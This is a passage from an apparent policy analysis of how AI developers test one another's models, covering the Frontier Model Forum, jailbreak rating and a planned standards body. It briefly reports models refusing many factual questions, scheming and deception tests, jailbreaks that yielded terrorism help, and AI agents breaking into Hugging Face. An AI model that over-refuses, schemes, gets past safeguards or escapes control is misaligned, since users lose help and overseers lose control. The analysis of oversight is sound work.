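In OpenAI's tests, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score for keeping a password secret. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in the tests for invented facts, which OpenAI ran without web access. These refusals led to fewer false statements but also fewer correct answers. The scheming tests used 13 scenarios, each run 100 times, and showed almost no difference between the two companies' models.

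Each company's test methods put the other's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic used a text-only set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with it in about 6 per cent of transcripts. OpenAI's automatic grader often marked politely worded refusals as failures, and did so more often with Claude models. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on one set of jailbreaks. Neither company claimed that its comparison was exact.

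It isn't clear that the exercise uncovered any serious danger the companies didn't already know about. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, although it valued the tests in areas it didn't usually examine, such as whistleblowing.

### Why two companies could arrange it

The companies avoided the hardest questions in shared evaluation. Because each used its own tests with few changes and neither handed over unreleased models or source code, they didn't have to agree on a common test or on how to protect that material. They mainly had to settle which filters to relax and when to publish.

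Each company was also both tester and tested. If one had written an unfair report, the other could have done the same on the same day. They exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of misunderstandings. Testing each other can encourage fairness, but it can also make testers too lenient, since each has a reason to spare the other embarrassment. The published reports don't seem lenient, though. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's models gave detailed help with terrorism, and both companies included tests on which their rival did better.

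The two developers had some outside help. Bowman and colleagues thank the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, for helping to set up the exercise. OpenAI had also designed its scheming tests with Apollo.

### What the exercise lacked

Neither company promised to repeat the testing, so a company that cut corners would not have forfeited any agreed future rounds. Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing.

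The two developers also had no common pass mark, and the problems with grading suggest they would have struggled to agree on one. If a certain jailbreak score had blocked a release, Anthropic could reasonably have blamed OpenAI's grader, and OpenAI could have blamed Anthropic's text-only set-up for a poor result in a test that involved tools.

The only consequence of a bad result was publicity. OpenAI didn't have to fix or withdraw GPT-4.1 after Anthropic reported the model's answers about attacks. The only direct penalty available to either company was ending the other's access, which would also have ended the testing. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that August because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. The companies still published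 their reports, but the dispute showed that access depended on each company's goodwill.

The most serious gap was that all the models tested were already public. Testing before release can prevent harm that later testing can only limit. Even a test just before release may come too late, because a developer can lose control of a model while still using it internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased, so an exercise limited to public models would not have examined them.

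Detection was therefore reasonably good for released models, where other researchers with API access could check at least some of the findings, but close to zero for everything else. A company could also have given its rival a more carefully filtered version of a model than its customers got. Neither report suggests that this happened or describes a safeguard against it.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the exercise, without Google, Meta or xAI. A developer can still study the released models of companies that don't take part. Anthropic, for example, later tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as its own, in more than 300,000 scenarios. But a company that doesn't take part has no reason to relax its filters for the tester, and it can ignore the results.

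### An attempt at a binding agreement

The companies may have come close to a more formal arrangement. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported talks on a second round of testing. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean summary of that story, says lawyers had worked early in the year on a legally binding contract. Under it, each company would have given the other API access to its commercially available models and promised not to keep the other's data.

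The promise about data probably reflects a fear of distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A safety tester collects many answers, which a rival could easily misuse. A contract would have made the promise enforceable in court, but the testers would still have had no access to unreleased models. The reported terms also include no passing score and no duty to act on the results.

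Reports differ on what became of the contract. SBS reported that both companies declined to comment, and that a person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the contract had been finalized before the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as continuing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but it relies on another outlet's summary. Most of these reports seem to draw on The Information's story, so their number adds little weight to any one version. The safest conclusion is that lawyers drafted an agreement and nobody has shown that the companies signed it. Neither company appears to have published a second joint evaluation by early December 2026.

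### The same exercise with more developers

The companies published no costs, and they disagreed about how much work the tests took. OpenAI called its tests "straightforward to run" and thought that shared software and standards would make the next round easier. Bowman and colleagues described a substantial logistical investment. Both accounts may be right, since Anthropic had people review thousands of long conversations, while OpenAI mostly reused standard tests.

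Even if each review takes few resources, the number of reviews grows as n(n − 1), by the earlier cross-testing formula. Each review needs its own access arrangement, including credentials, relaxed filters and a contact for software problems. If each pair of developers signs its own contract, there are half as many contracts as access arrangements. In 2025 the companies put forward an average of three models each, and the last row of the table is based on the same average.

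| Requirement | 2 developers | 3 developers | 6 developers | 12 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party agreements | 1 | 3 | 15 | 66 |
| Access arrangements | 2 | 6 | 30 | 132 |
| Tests of one model by one rival | 6 | 18 | 90 | 396 |

Three developers could probably manage this with the staff they have. With twelve, each company would have to negotiate with eleven others, test 33 models and check eleven draft reports about its own models. Adding the twelfth developer would require eleven new agreements and 22 new access arrangements.

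A single contract for the whole group would replace the 66 agreements, but twelve legal departments would have to agree on the wording, and the 132 access arrangements would remain. Two companies can settle a complaint about a grader with a phone call, but a larger group would need written rules on which tests count and who decides when testers disagree.

Bowman and colleagues suggest publishing the test materials instead, so that any developer or outside evaluator can use them. Twelve developers would then need only twelve publications. However, a company that runs a rival's test on its own model is again evaluating itself, and it could train the model to pass the published test.

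### Musk's proposal

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, proposed a much larger version of the exercise at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September 2026. He said his company, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese developers should test one another's models before release. ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) quotes him as saying that every company's safety tests should run on every other company's models. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he conceded the scheme might not be perfect but thought it much more likely to find problems.

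Musk made a more specific proposal in an earlier interview with The Economist. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*, he suggested giving rivals one or two weeks to inspect each new model and report any dangers to the governments in Washington and Beijing. This would fill the biggest gap in the 2025 exercise and send the results to governments with the power to act on them. It still wouldn't define what counts as a failure or require a developer to delay a release.

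With nine developers, the proposal would need 36 two-party agreements and 72 access arrangements. Twenty of the 36 pairs would join an American company to a Chinese one, where export controls and data laws cause the most trouble. If each developer released four models a year, every company would have to inspect 32 rival models. At two weeks each, the inspections would take 64 weeks a year, so some would have to overlap.

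The sanction might come from the courts. Musk argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised the alarm. Ehsan sees this as a reason for companies to stay out, because joining creates a written record of known risks. He writes for an investment site and cites no legal cases, but the incentive he describes is plausible. It would weaken any voluntary scheme but largely disappear if the law required every developer to take part.

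Antitrust law is another deterrent. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements and concerns the pace of development, not testing. But if competitors agreed that each would hold back a new model for two weeks, they could face a similar lawsuit.

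Musk acknowledged that his rivals hadn't accepted the idea. OpenAI has since turned to independent evaluators. ITPro reports that Apollo will see some of OpenAI's unreleased models, which is more access than Anthropic got in 2025 or would have got under the draft contract. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that even independent evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to competitors, and that one measure under discussion would bar those evaluators from working at another lab at the same time. A developer with that worry is unlikely to let a competitor's staff examine a model before release without an intermediary. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning could be that intermediary. The three had already been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September,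 according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

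## An industry association: the Frontier Model Forum

Since 2023, the Frontier Model Forum has given developers a way to cooperate on safety without opening their models to rivals. The association writes guidance on evaluation, runs a confidential channel for warnings between members, and funds outside researchers who build new tests. Each member still tests its own models and decides what to do about the results.

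### Who belongs

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Information Today Europe's *The Frontier Model Forum espouses safe and responsible development of AI models* lists enabling "independent, standardized evaluations" among its founding aims. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six companies to a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). xAI was the only major American developer outside the Forum, and no Chinese developer belonged to it.

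To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum also expects applicants to acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Applicants must show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and that they support outside research, including third-party evaluations. They must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

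These criteria favour companies that already accept the case for testing. A developer that denies the risks or skips safety reviews wouldn't qualify.

### Governance and money

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names six board members, one from each company. Four have job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs, and none comes from outside the industry. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* (October 2023), the Forum promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives "over the coming months", but the annual report, published two years later, lists no such board.

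The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If all six members had paid equal fees in 2025, each fee would have been about $500,000. The Forum spent between 55 and 61 per cent of its budget on programmes in each year. It publishes no staff count, but $3 million would not pay for many people who could test a frontier model.

### Common methods

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs, five longer technical reports and one research update, according to its *Publications* page. About half of them deal with evaluations or with the thresholds at which a result should lead to stronger safeguards. Because test results can be dangerous or commercially sensitive, a brief from March 2025 sorts the results of biological tests into those that companies should publish, those that only trusted experts should see and those that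 should stay private.

Members have also converged on the same kind of safety plan. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. These frameworks set capability thresholds, provide for testing whether a model has reached them, and call for extra safeguards if it has. But two companies with similar frameworks could still judge the same model differently, and the report says that setting thresholds and testing against them is difficult.

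In the autumn of 2026 the Forum made a more direct attempt at common measurement with a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that a jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three:

- Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools.
- Capability scope measures how many kinds of attack it works for.
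- Ease of deployment is higher if a novice can use it with little effort.
- Ease of discovery is higher if anyone can look it up.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how much the other three can affect that rating. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic would add little capability, because criminals already sell that service.

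A common scale could reduce the kind of grading disagreement that made OpenAI's and Anthropic's results hard to compare in 2025. But *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* says the Frontier Model Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

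Anthropic had published its own draft scale in July because it saw no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. If Anthropic helped, one member did much of the work on a method that everyone can use, as Olson's theory would predict.

### Sharing warnings

All six members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

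1. Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt the data a model learns from.
2. Threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, along with details of likely attackers and their methods.
3. Capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a rival's jailbreak to design a test or to create training data that fixes a known weakness, but it may not use information about a rival's dangerous capability to improve a product. This restriction addresses one of the main reasons developers hesitate to share results, though a breach would be hard to prove once a company's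 engineers knew the capability was possible.

The Forum also set up legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. These safeguards evidently left some legal doubt, since Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that effective sharing depended on clear guidance about what antitrust and export-control law allows.

Members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has used the agreement to develop datasets for evaluating how models handle requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it hasn't published figures that would let outsiders judge their size.

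Enforcement is equally hard to assess. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum will enforce it, if at all. If a member kept quiet about a serious flaw, the other members would struggle to notice, because they wouldn't know it had found one.

Members probably share information most readily when they have a commercial reason to. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese distillation attempts, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying Bloomberg's reporting. Distillation is partly a safety matter, because it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, but it also threatens the three companies' sales.

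The Forum wants to keep this channel separate from mandatory incident reporting, in which a company notifies the government after a serious event. It argues that companies will share less if an early warning to their peers can trigger a legal duty to report. The concern is reasonable, but strict separation leaves public authorities dependent on what companies choose to tell them about near misses. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to try voluntary sharing with frontier developers that aren't members, and in May it was still working on those plans.

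### The AI Safety Fund

The founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for independent research, including standardised evaluations. The Forum's annual report puts the fund at $12 million, while other Forum pages describe it as more than $10 million. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, whom the Forum chose from over 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

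Some of this money paid for tests that developers can share. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. These tests are probably the Forum's clearest contribution to shared evaluation, because any number of developers can run a test that is paid for once.

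The sums are small for this industry. A company at the RAISE Act's revenue threshold would take in the total of both rounds in about a week. The fund has also become less independent, because an association of developers now oversees grants for tests of its own members' models. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then.

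### What the Forum cannot do

The Forum doesn't appear to test its members' models. Its guidance covers how companies and outside assessors should test, and its planned trials of the jailbreak scale are meant to check the scale itself. Its public documents also don't describe any audits of members. Applicants must provide evidence of their safety processes, but the published criteria don't include any later inspection, so a company could let those processes lapse after joining.

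The Forum's publications to the end of July 2026 include no report of a member breaking a commitment. Its published criteria contain no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. The bylaws may provide for expulsion, but the Forum had not announced any expulsions. Expelling a member would also harm the others, because they and the offender would lose access to each other's warnings. With only six members, losing one member's warnings could leave a serious gap.

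In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Harvard law student Mark Thomas gives two examples of safety commitments weakening under competition. He reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models and that OpenAI reduced its testing time before release. Both companies were still Forum members in June 2026. The Forum's entry criteria require a review that could delay a release, but they don't specify the review's length or a passing score, so neither change necessarily broke them. Thomas notes that the Forum lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight, so it couldn't have required either company to reverse its change.

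### Whether growth changed its work

The Forum's membership has grown only once, from four to six. Its dated publications give a rough before-and-after comparison.

| Period | Members | Briefs, technical reports and research updates |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2023 to 19 May 2024 (10 months) | 4 | 2 |
| 20 May 2024 to 19 May 2025 (12 months) | 6 | 10 |
| 20 May 2025 to 19 May 2026 (12 months) | 6 | 9 |
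| 20 May to 31 July 2026 (over 2 months) | 6 | 3 |

The Forum's output didn't fall when Amazon and Meta joined, but this is weak evidence that they increased it. The Forum had no executive director for its first three months, and most new organisations take time to start publishing. New members' fees may have helped, since revenue rose by half between the two financial years. But the Forum published no briefs or technical reports between early August 2025 and late January 2026, although its membership hadn't changed, so other factors also affect its pace.

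The Forum's briefs became more specific as it grew, although a larger group might have been expected to settle for vaguer guidance. The first two explained red-teaming and how to measure training computation, while later ones covered biological thresholds, third-party assessments and the security of AI agents. But the field also learned a great deal in those years, so four members might have written much the same documents. It is also unclear whether four companies would have worked out the information-sharing agreement in less than a year. The evidence doesn't settle whether growth made any difference, and it is an even weaker guide to what would happen with twelve members, some of them Chinese.

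### Does it discourage regulation?

The Forum's motives have been under suspicion since its first day. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, asked whether rival companies working together might gain undue influence over future rules. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told him that any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. Fagan thought lawmakers would need the companies' expertise but would be responsible for avoiding lax policies that the industry had practically co-written.

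A more serious criticism is that the Forum discourages regulation altogether by making voluntary work look sufficient. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, companies forestall laws in much the same way.

The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures. But in the same testimony, he urged policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels, including the Forum's, instead of creating entirely new ones. The Forum has also submitted five public comments to the US government and warned against broad definitions of the incidents that companies must report. It is clearly trying to shape regulation, even if its advice is sound. There is much less evidence that it has prevented any regulation. The EU and New York passed AI laws after the Forum began work, and because its members also lobby separately, its own influence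 is hard to isolate.

The Forum's defenders can reply that common methods have to exist before anyone can enforce them. A regulator can't fairly punish a company for failing a test if assessors disagree about how to score it. Thomas's own proposal supports this reply, because it relies on agreed tests and thresholds. He calls the Forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory organisation, and wants Congress to give it binding powers under a new federal agency. In his example, a model that scored above a set threshold on a Forum test of biological risk would need further tests before release. If the developer skipped them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer.

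The reply justifies developing methods first, but it doesn't explain why members haven't committed to using the methods they already have. They could, for instance, promise to run the Virology Capabilities Test before every major release and let an outsider confirm the score. Five of the 18 issue briefs have "preliminary" in their titles, which is understandable in a new field, but companies release models without waiting for the final versions. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be separate from the Forum.

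## Three developers plan a standards body: the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By the autumn of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to set common safety standards for frontier models. It might test models itself, which the Frontier Model Forum doesn't appear to do. The three companies first wanted the US government to oversee it, then decided to go ahead on their own. Most public information about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, so the many later reports add little independent confirmation.

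### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published the original idea on 14 July 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

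The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The developer would submit the model for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, as well as signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. The body would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult the developers about them, but it would eventually write its own and keep them private so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

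Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US. This requirement would be the scheme's strongest means of enforcement, because losing American customers would hurt a large developer far more than the RAISE Act's fines. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country, but would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities.

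Hassabis had discussed the plan beforehand with nearly every major AI lab, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. It helps that the industry is small enough for one executive to consult nearly all the others in person. But an anonymous AI leader warned that industry agreement would not be enough without the US government.

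### How the government dropped out

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking developers to improve their models more slowly. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises the three steps he proposed. Outside evaluators would get permanent access to each company, frontier developers would coordinate on common safety standards, and democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate with each other. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Hassabis replied the same day, saying that the essay pointed in the right direction and linking it to his own proposal. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea.

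By then, the White House had considered a public–private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan was delayed, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report. The summary attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

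Self-governance was therefore the developers' second choice. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had also called for a government regulatory body. Amodei wrote in his September essay that regulation covering all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to set the pace, because it would reach companies that refused to cooperate. He had already complained about slow governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

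Ayres and Braithwaite would also let an industry try regulating itself first, with stricter controls to follow if it failed. In September 2026, American developers had little reason to expect such controls from Washington. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", The Straits Times reported, and Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections. The three companies may still regulate themselves strictly, especially after the Hugging Face break-in, but the threat of federal law was putting little pressure on them to do so.

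### What the authority would do

李 lists four functions that the working group had in mind:

- supporting outside testers who examine models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out what each company must do to keep the safety promises it has already made;
- deciding which organisations and individuals are qualified to audit developers.

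The third function could be useful because developers' safety claims are often too vague for outsiders to verify. If Google and OpenAI both promise "adequate" testing of biological risks, a common standard could specify which tests to run, how many attempts to allow and which score requires stronger safeguards. An auditor could then check whether each company had met the standard.

Letting SAFA qualify auditors creates a conflict of interest. Developers would presumably fund the authority, as Hassabis proposed, and the authority would decide who may audit them. It could refuse to qualify an auditor who had embarrassed a member, or never approve a very strict one. An independent board and published criteria would reduce that risk, but nobody has described either for SAFA.

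The working group was still discussing whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing. Some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up with more complex models, and ETV Bharat reports similar doubts in the industry about its technical expertise. One option was to add to CAISI's tests. Tests by another body might catch something the government missed, but their results could also contradict CAISI's, and nobody had settled which would prevail.

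A common tester would at least limit the number of reviews. If each of the three companies released four models a year and every review took the full 30 days, the authority would carry out 12 reviews a year, or about one at a time. If the eleven American and Chinese developers counted earlier all joined, it would carry out 44 a year, three or four at a time. Full cross-testing would require 24 reviews a year for three developers and 440 for eleven.

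The fixed cost is harder to justify for such a small group, since in the earlier illustration three developers would pay less to test one another. The extra money would buy them a tester that isn't a competitor. The cost per company falls as others join, so in this respect a larger authority would be better for its founders too.

The reported candidates for its senior posts suggest that the group wanted credibility with both parties in Washington. They included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. 李 cautions that the group had not formally approached everyone on the list. Two of these choices would create conflicts of interest. Barnes would be advising a body that qualifies her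 own organisation, which assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

### What remained unsettled

The working group hadn't decided how companies would join or how much say later members would have. It didn't expect to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, although the standards could cover their models if those models became capable enough. It is unclear how a private body would apply its standards to a company that hadn't agreed to them. It could test released models through their public interfaces, as Anthropic has done with its rivals' models, or download open ones, but it couldn't see anything a developer kept inside the company.

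The definition of "frontier" was also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation, so its members would in effect decide which competitors had to take part. A high threshold would exempt companies that are just behind the leaders but can still build dangerous models, while a low one would impose the leaders' procedures on much smaller companies.

Stan reports that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. A private body could publish a bad result, withdraw a certificate or expel a member, but the effect of those penalties depends on demand for the certificate. Losing certification would be serious if hospitals, banks and government departments refused to buy uncertified models, but no such demand exists yet. Only a government could impose the penalty in Hassabis's proposal, exclusion from the US market.

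Voluntary submission can also fail when it is most useful. In September 2026 Anthropic decided not to give its new model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Fladgate describes this as a first for a major model and a departure from what Anthropic and most other leading developers had done for two years. The institute had no power to require the testing. Anthropic is one of the three companies planning SAFA, and without a binding contract it could skip the authority's tests too.

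SAFA may not exist yet, so it is best regarded as a plan for now. In September the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but as of 4 December 2026 none of the three companies appears to have confirmed it or published a charter, a list of members or a standard.

### Agreeing on tests and agreeing on pace

American courts treat agreements between competitors in two main ways. Some, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without asking whether the companies had a good reason. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

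Developers who agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities have a reasonable case under the second approach, because each can still decide what to build and when to release it, and customers learn more about what they are buying. An agreement on pace is much harder to defend. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which are among the main things antitrust law exists to prevent. US law protects joint research, but the firm considers that protection only partial.

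A company that holds back its own product largely avoids the problem. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model failed to meet the company's safety standards, and it didn't need any rival's consent. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had instead promised one another to cancel any model with similar results, they would have agreed to limit what they sold, for the same safety reason.

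A standards body would blur this distinction. If members agree to submit each model 30 days before release, they have agreed on a testing procedure, but they may also have delayed every new product by a month. An agreement not to release models that fail would restrict them further. A coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis would allow in an emergency, is plainly an agreement on pace. Stronger sanctions carry greater legal risk, and self-governance among rivals already has few strong sanctions.

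Even ordinary cooperation carries some antitrust risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from testing jointly or sharing information even when the benefits are clear. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

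A legal duty would remove most of this difficulty. If Congress required frontier models to pass a test before release, developers that waited for the result would be obeying a statute, and it would be hard to accuse them of conspiracy. When the executive order stalled, the three companies lost the legal protection and the means of enforcement that federal oversight would have given them.

### The request for a waiver

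Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, but accounts of its purpose differ. Fladgate says it would let developers coordinate on safety standards. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says it would let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The difference matters because developers can probably do much of the work on safety standards without a waiver, while they need one most to discuss limits on pace.

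OpenAI holds that no waiver is necessary. That is plausible for most of SAFA's reported functions, because rules for reporting incidents or qualifying auditors don't stop anyone from releasing a product. The assumption would be much riskier if SAFA tried to delay releases or organise a slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", with companies already at the frontier protecting themselves from challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

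Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since companies could use a waiver for safety talks to discuss prices, customers or launch dates. Congress could make the waiver less useful for building a cartel by limiting it to named subjects, having an official attend the meetings, requiring published minutes and making it expire after a year or two.

As a smaller step, the FTC and the Justice Department could issue guidance. An article in Lawfare suggests that the agencies announce they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason instead of treating it as illegal per se. Guidance is quicker than legislation, but it would not stop private lawsuits like the one consumers brought against four developers over an alleged slowdown agreement.

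That case may be weak, because executives who publicly endorse an essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything. Company lawyers still have reason to worry, because plaintiffs may obtain internal messages during a lawsuit, and US law lets those who win antitrust damages collect three times their losses. A lawyer who reads the complaint might well advise a company to avoid any meeting about release timing, even one that would have made a dangerous launch less likely.

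### What the founders gain by leaving rivals out

Three companies that want common standards can agree on them faster than a larger group that includes an opponent. Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Zuckerberg thinks developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. If Meta had an equal vote on SAFA's rules, they would probably be weaker or long delayed. Its absence from the first round may therefore suit Meta as much as the founders.

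The founders also have more in common with each other than with most outsiders. They mainly sell access to closed models, so a rule requiring a developer to restrict a model after a failed test makes sense for all three. They had also spent months sharing warnings through the Forum. SpaceXAI's position is less clear, because Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, but reports of the working group don't list his company among its members.

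The disadvantage is that the three would be paying for benefits that others share. The earlier assumption was that each evaluation brings developers benefits worth twice its cost, divided equally. If the five largest American developers share the benefits, each of the three gets back 1.2 for every 1 it spends. If all eleven American and Chinese developers share them, each of the three gets back only about 0.55, and at least six developers would have to contribute before any contributor came out ahead. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic probably get more than an equal share, so their actual returns are probably higher, but the problem gets worse as more companies reach the frontier.

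Holding each new model for a 30-day review would also give rivals outside the group a month to catch up or win customers. Members might accept that while they are well ahead, but one that had fallen behind would be tempted to submit a model late, ask for an exception or leave.

Foreign developers have even less reason to join. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that the only incentive Hassabis offers them is access to the US market, which would depend on passing the tests. Without government backing, SAFA can't grant or deny that access. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States. A Chinese company that publishes its models' weights could ignore SAFA, and American customers could still download the models.

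### The charge of entrenchment

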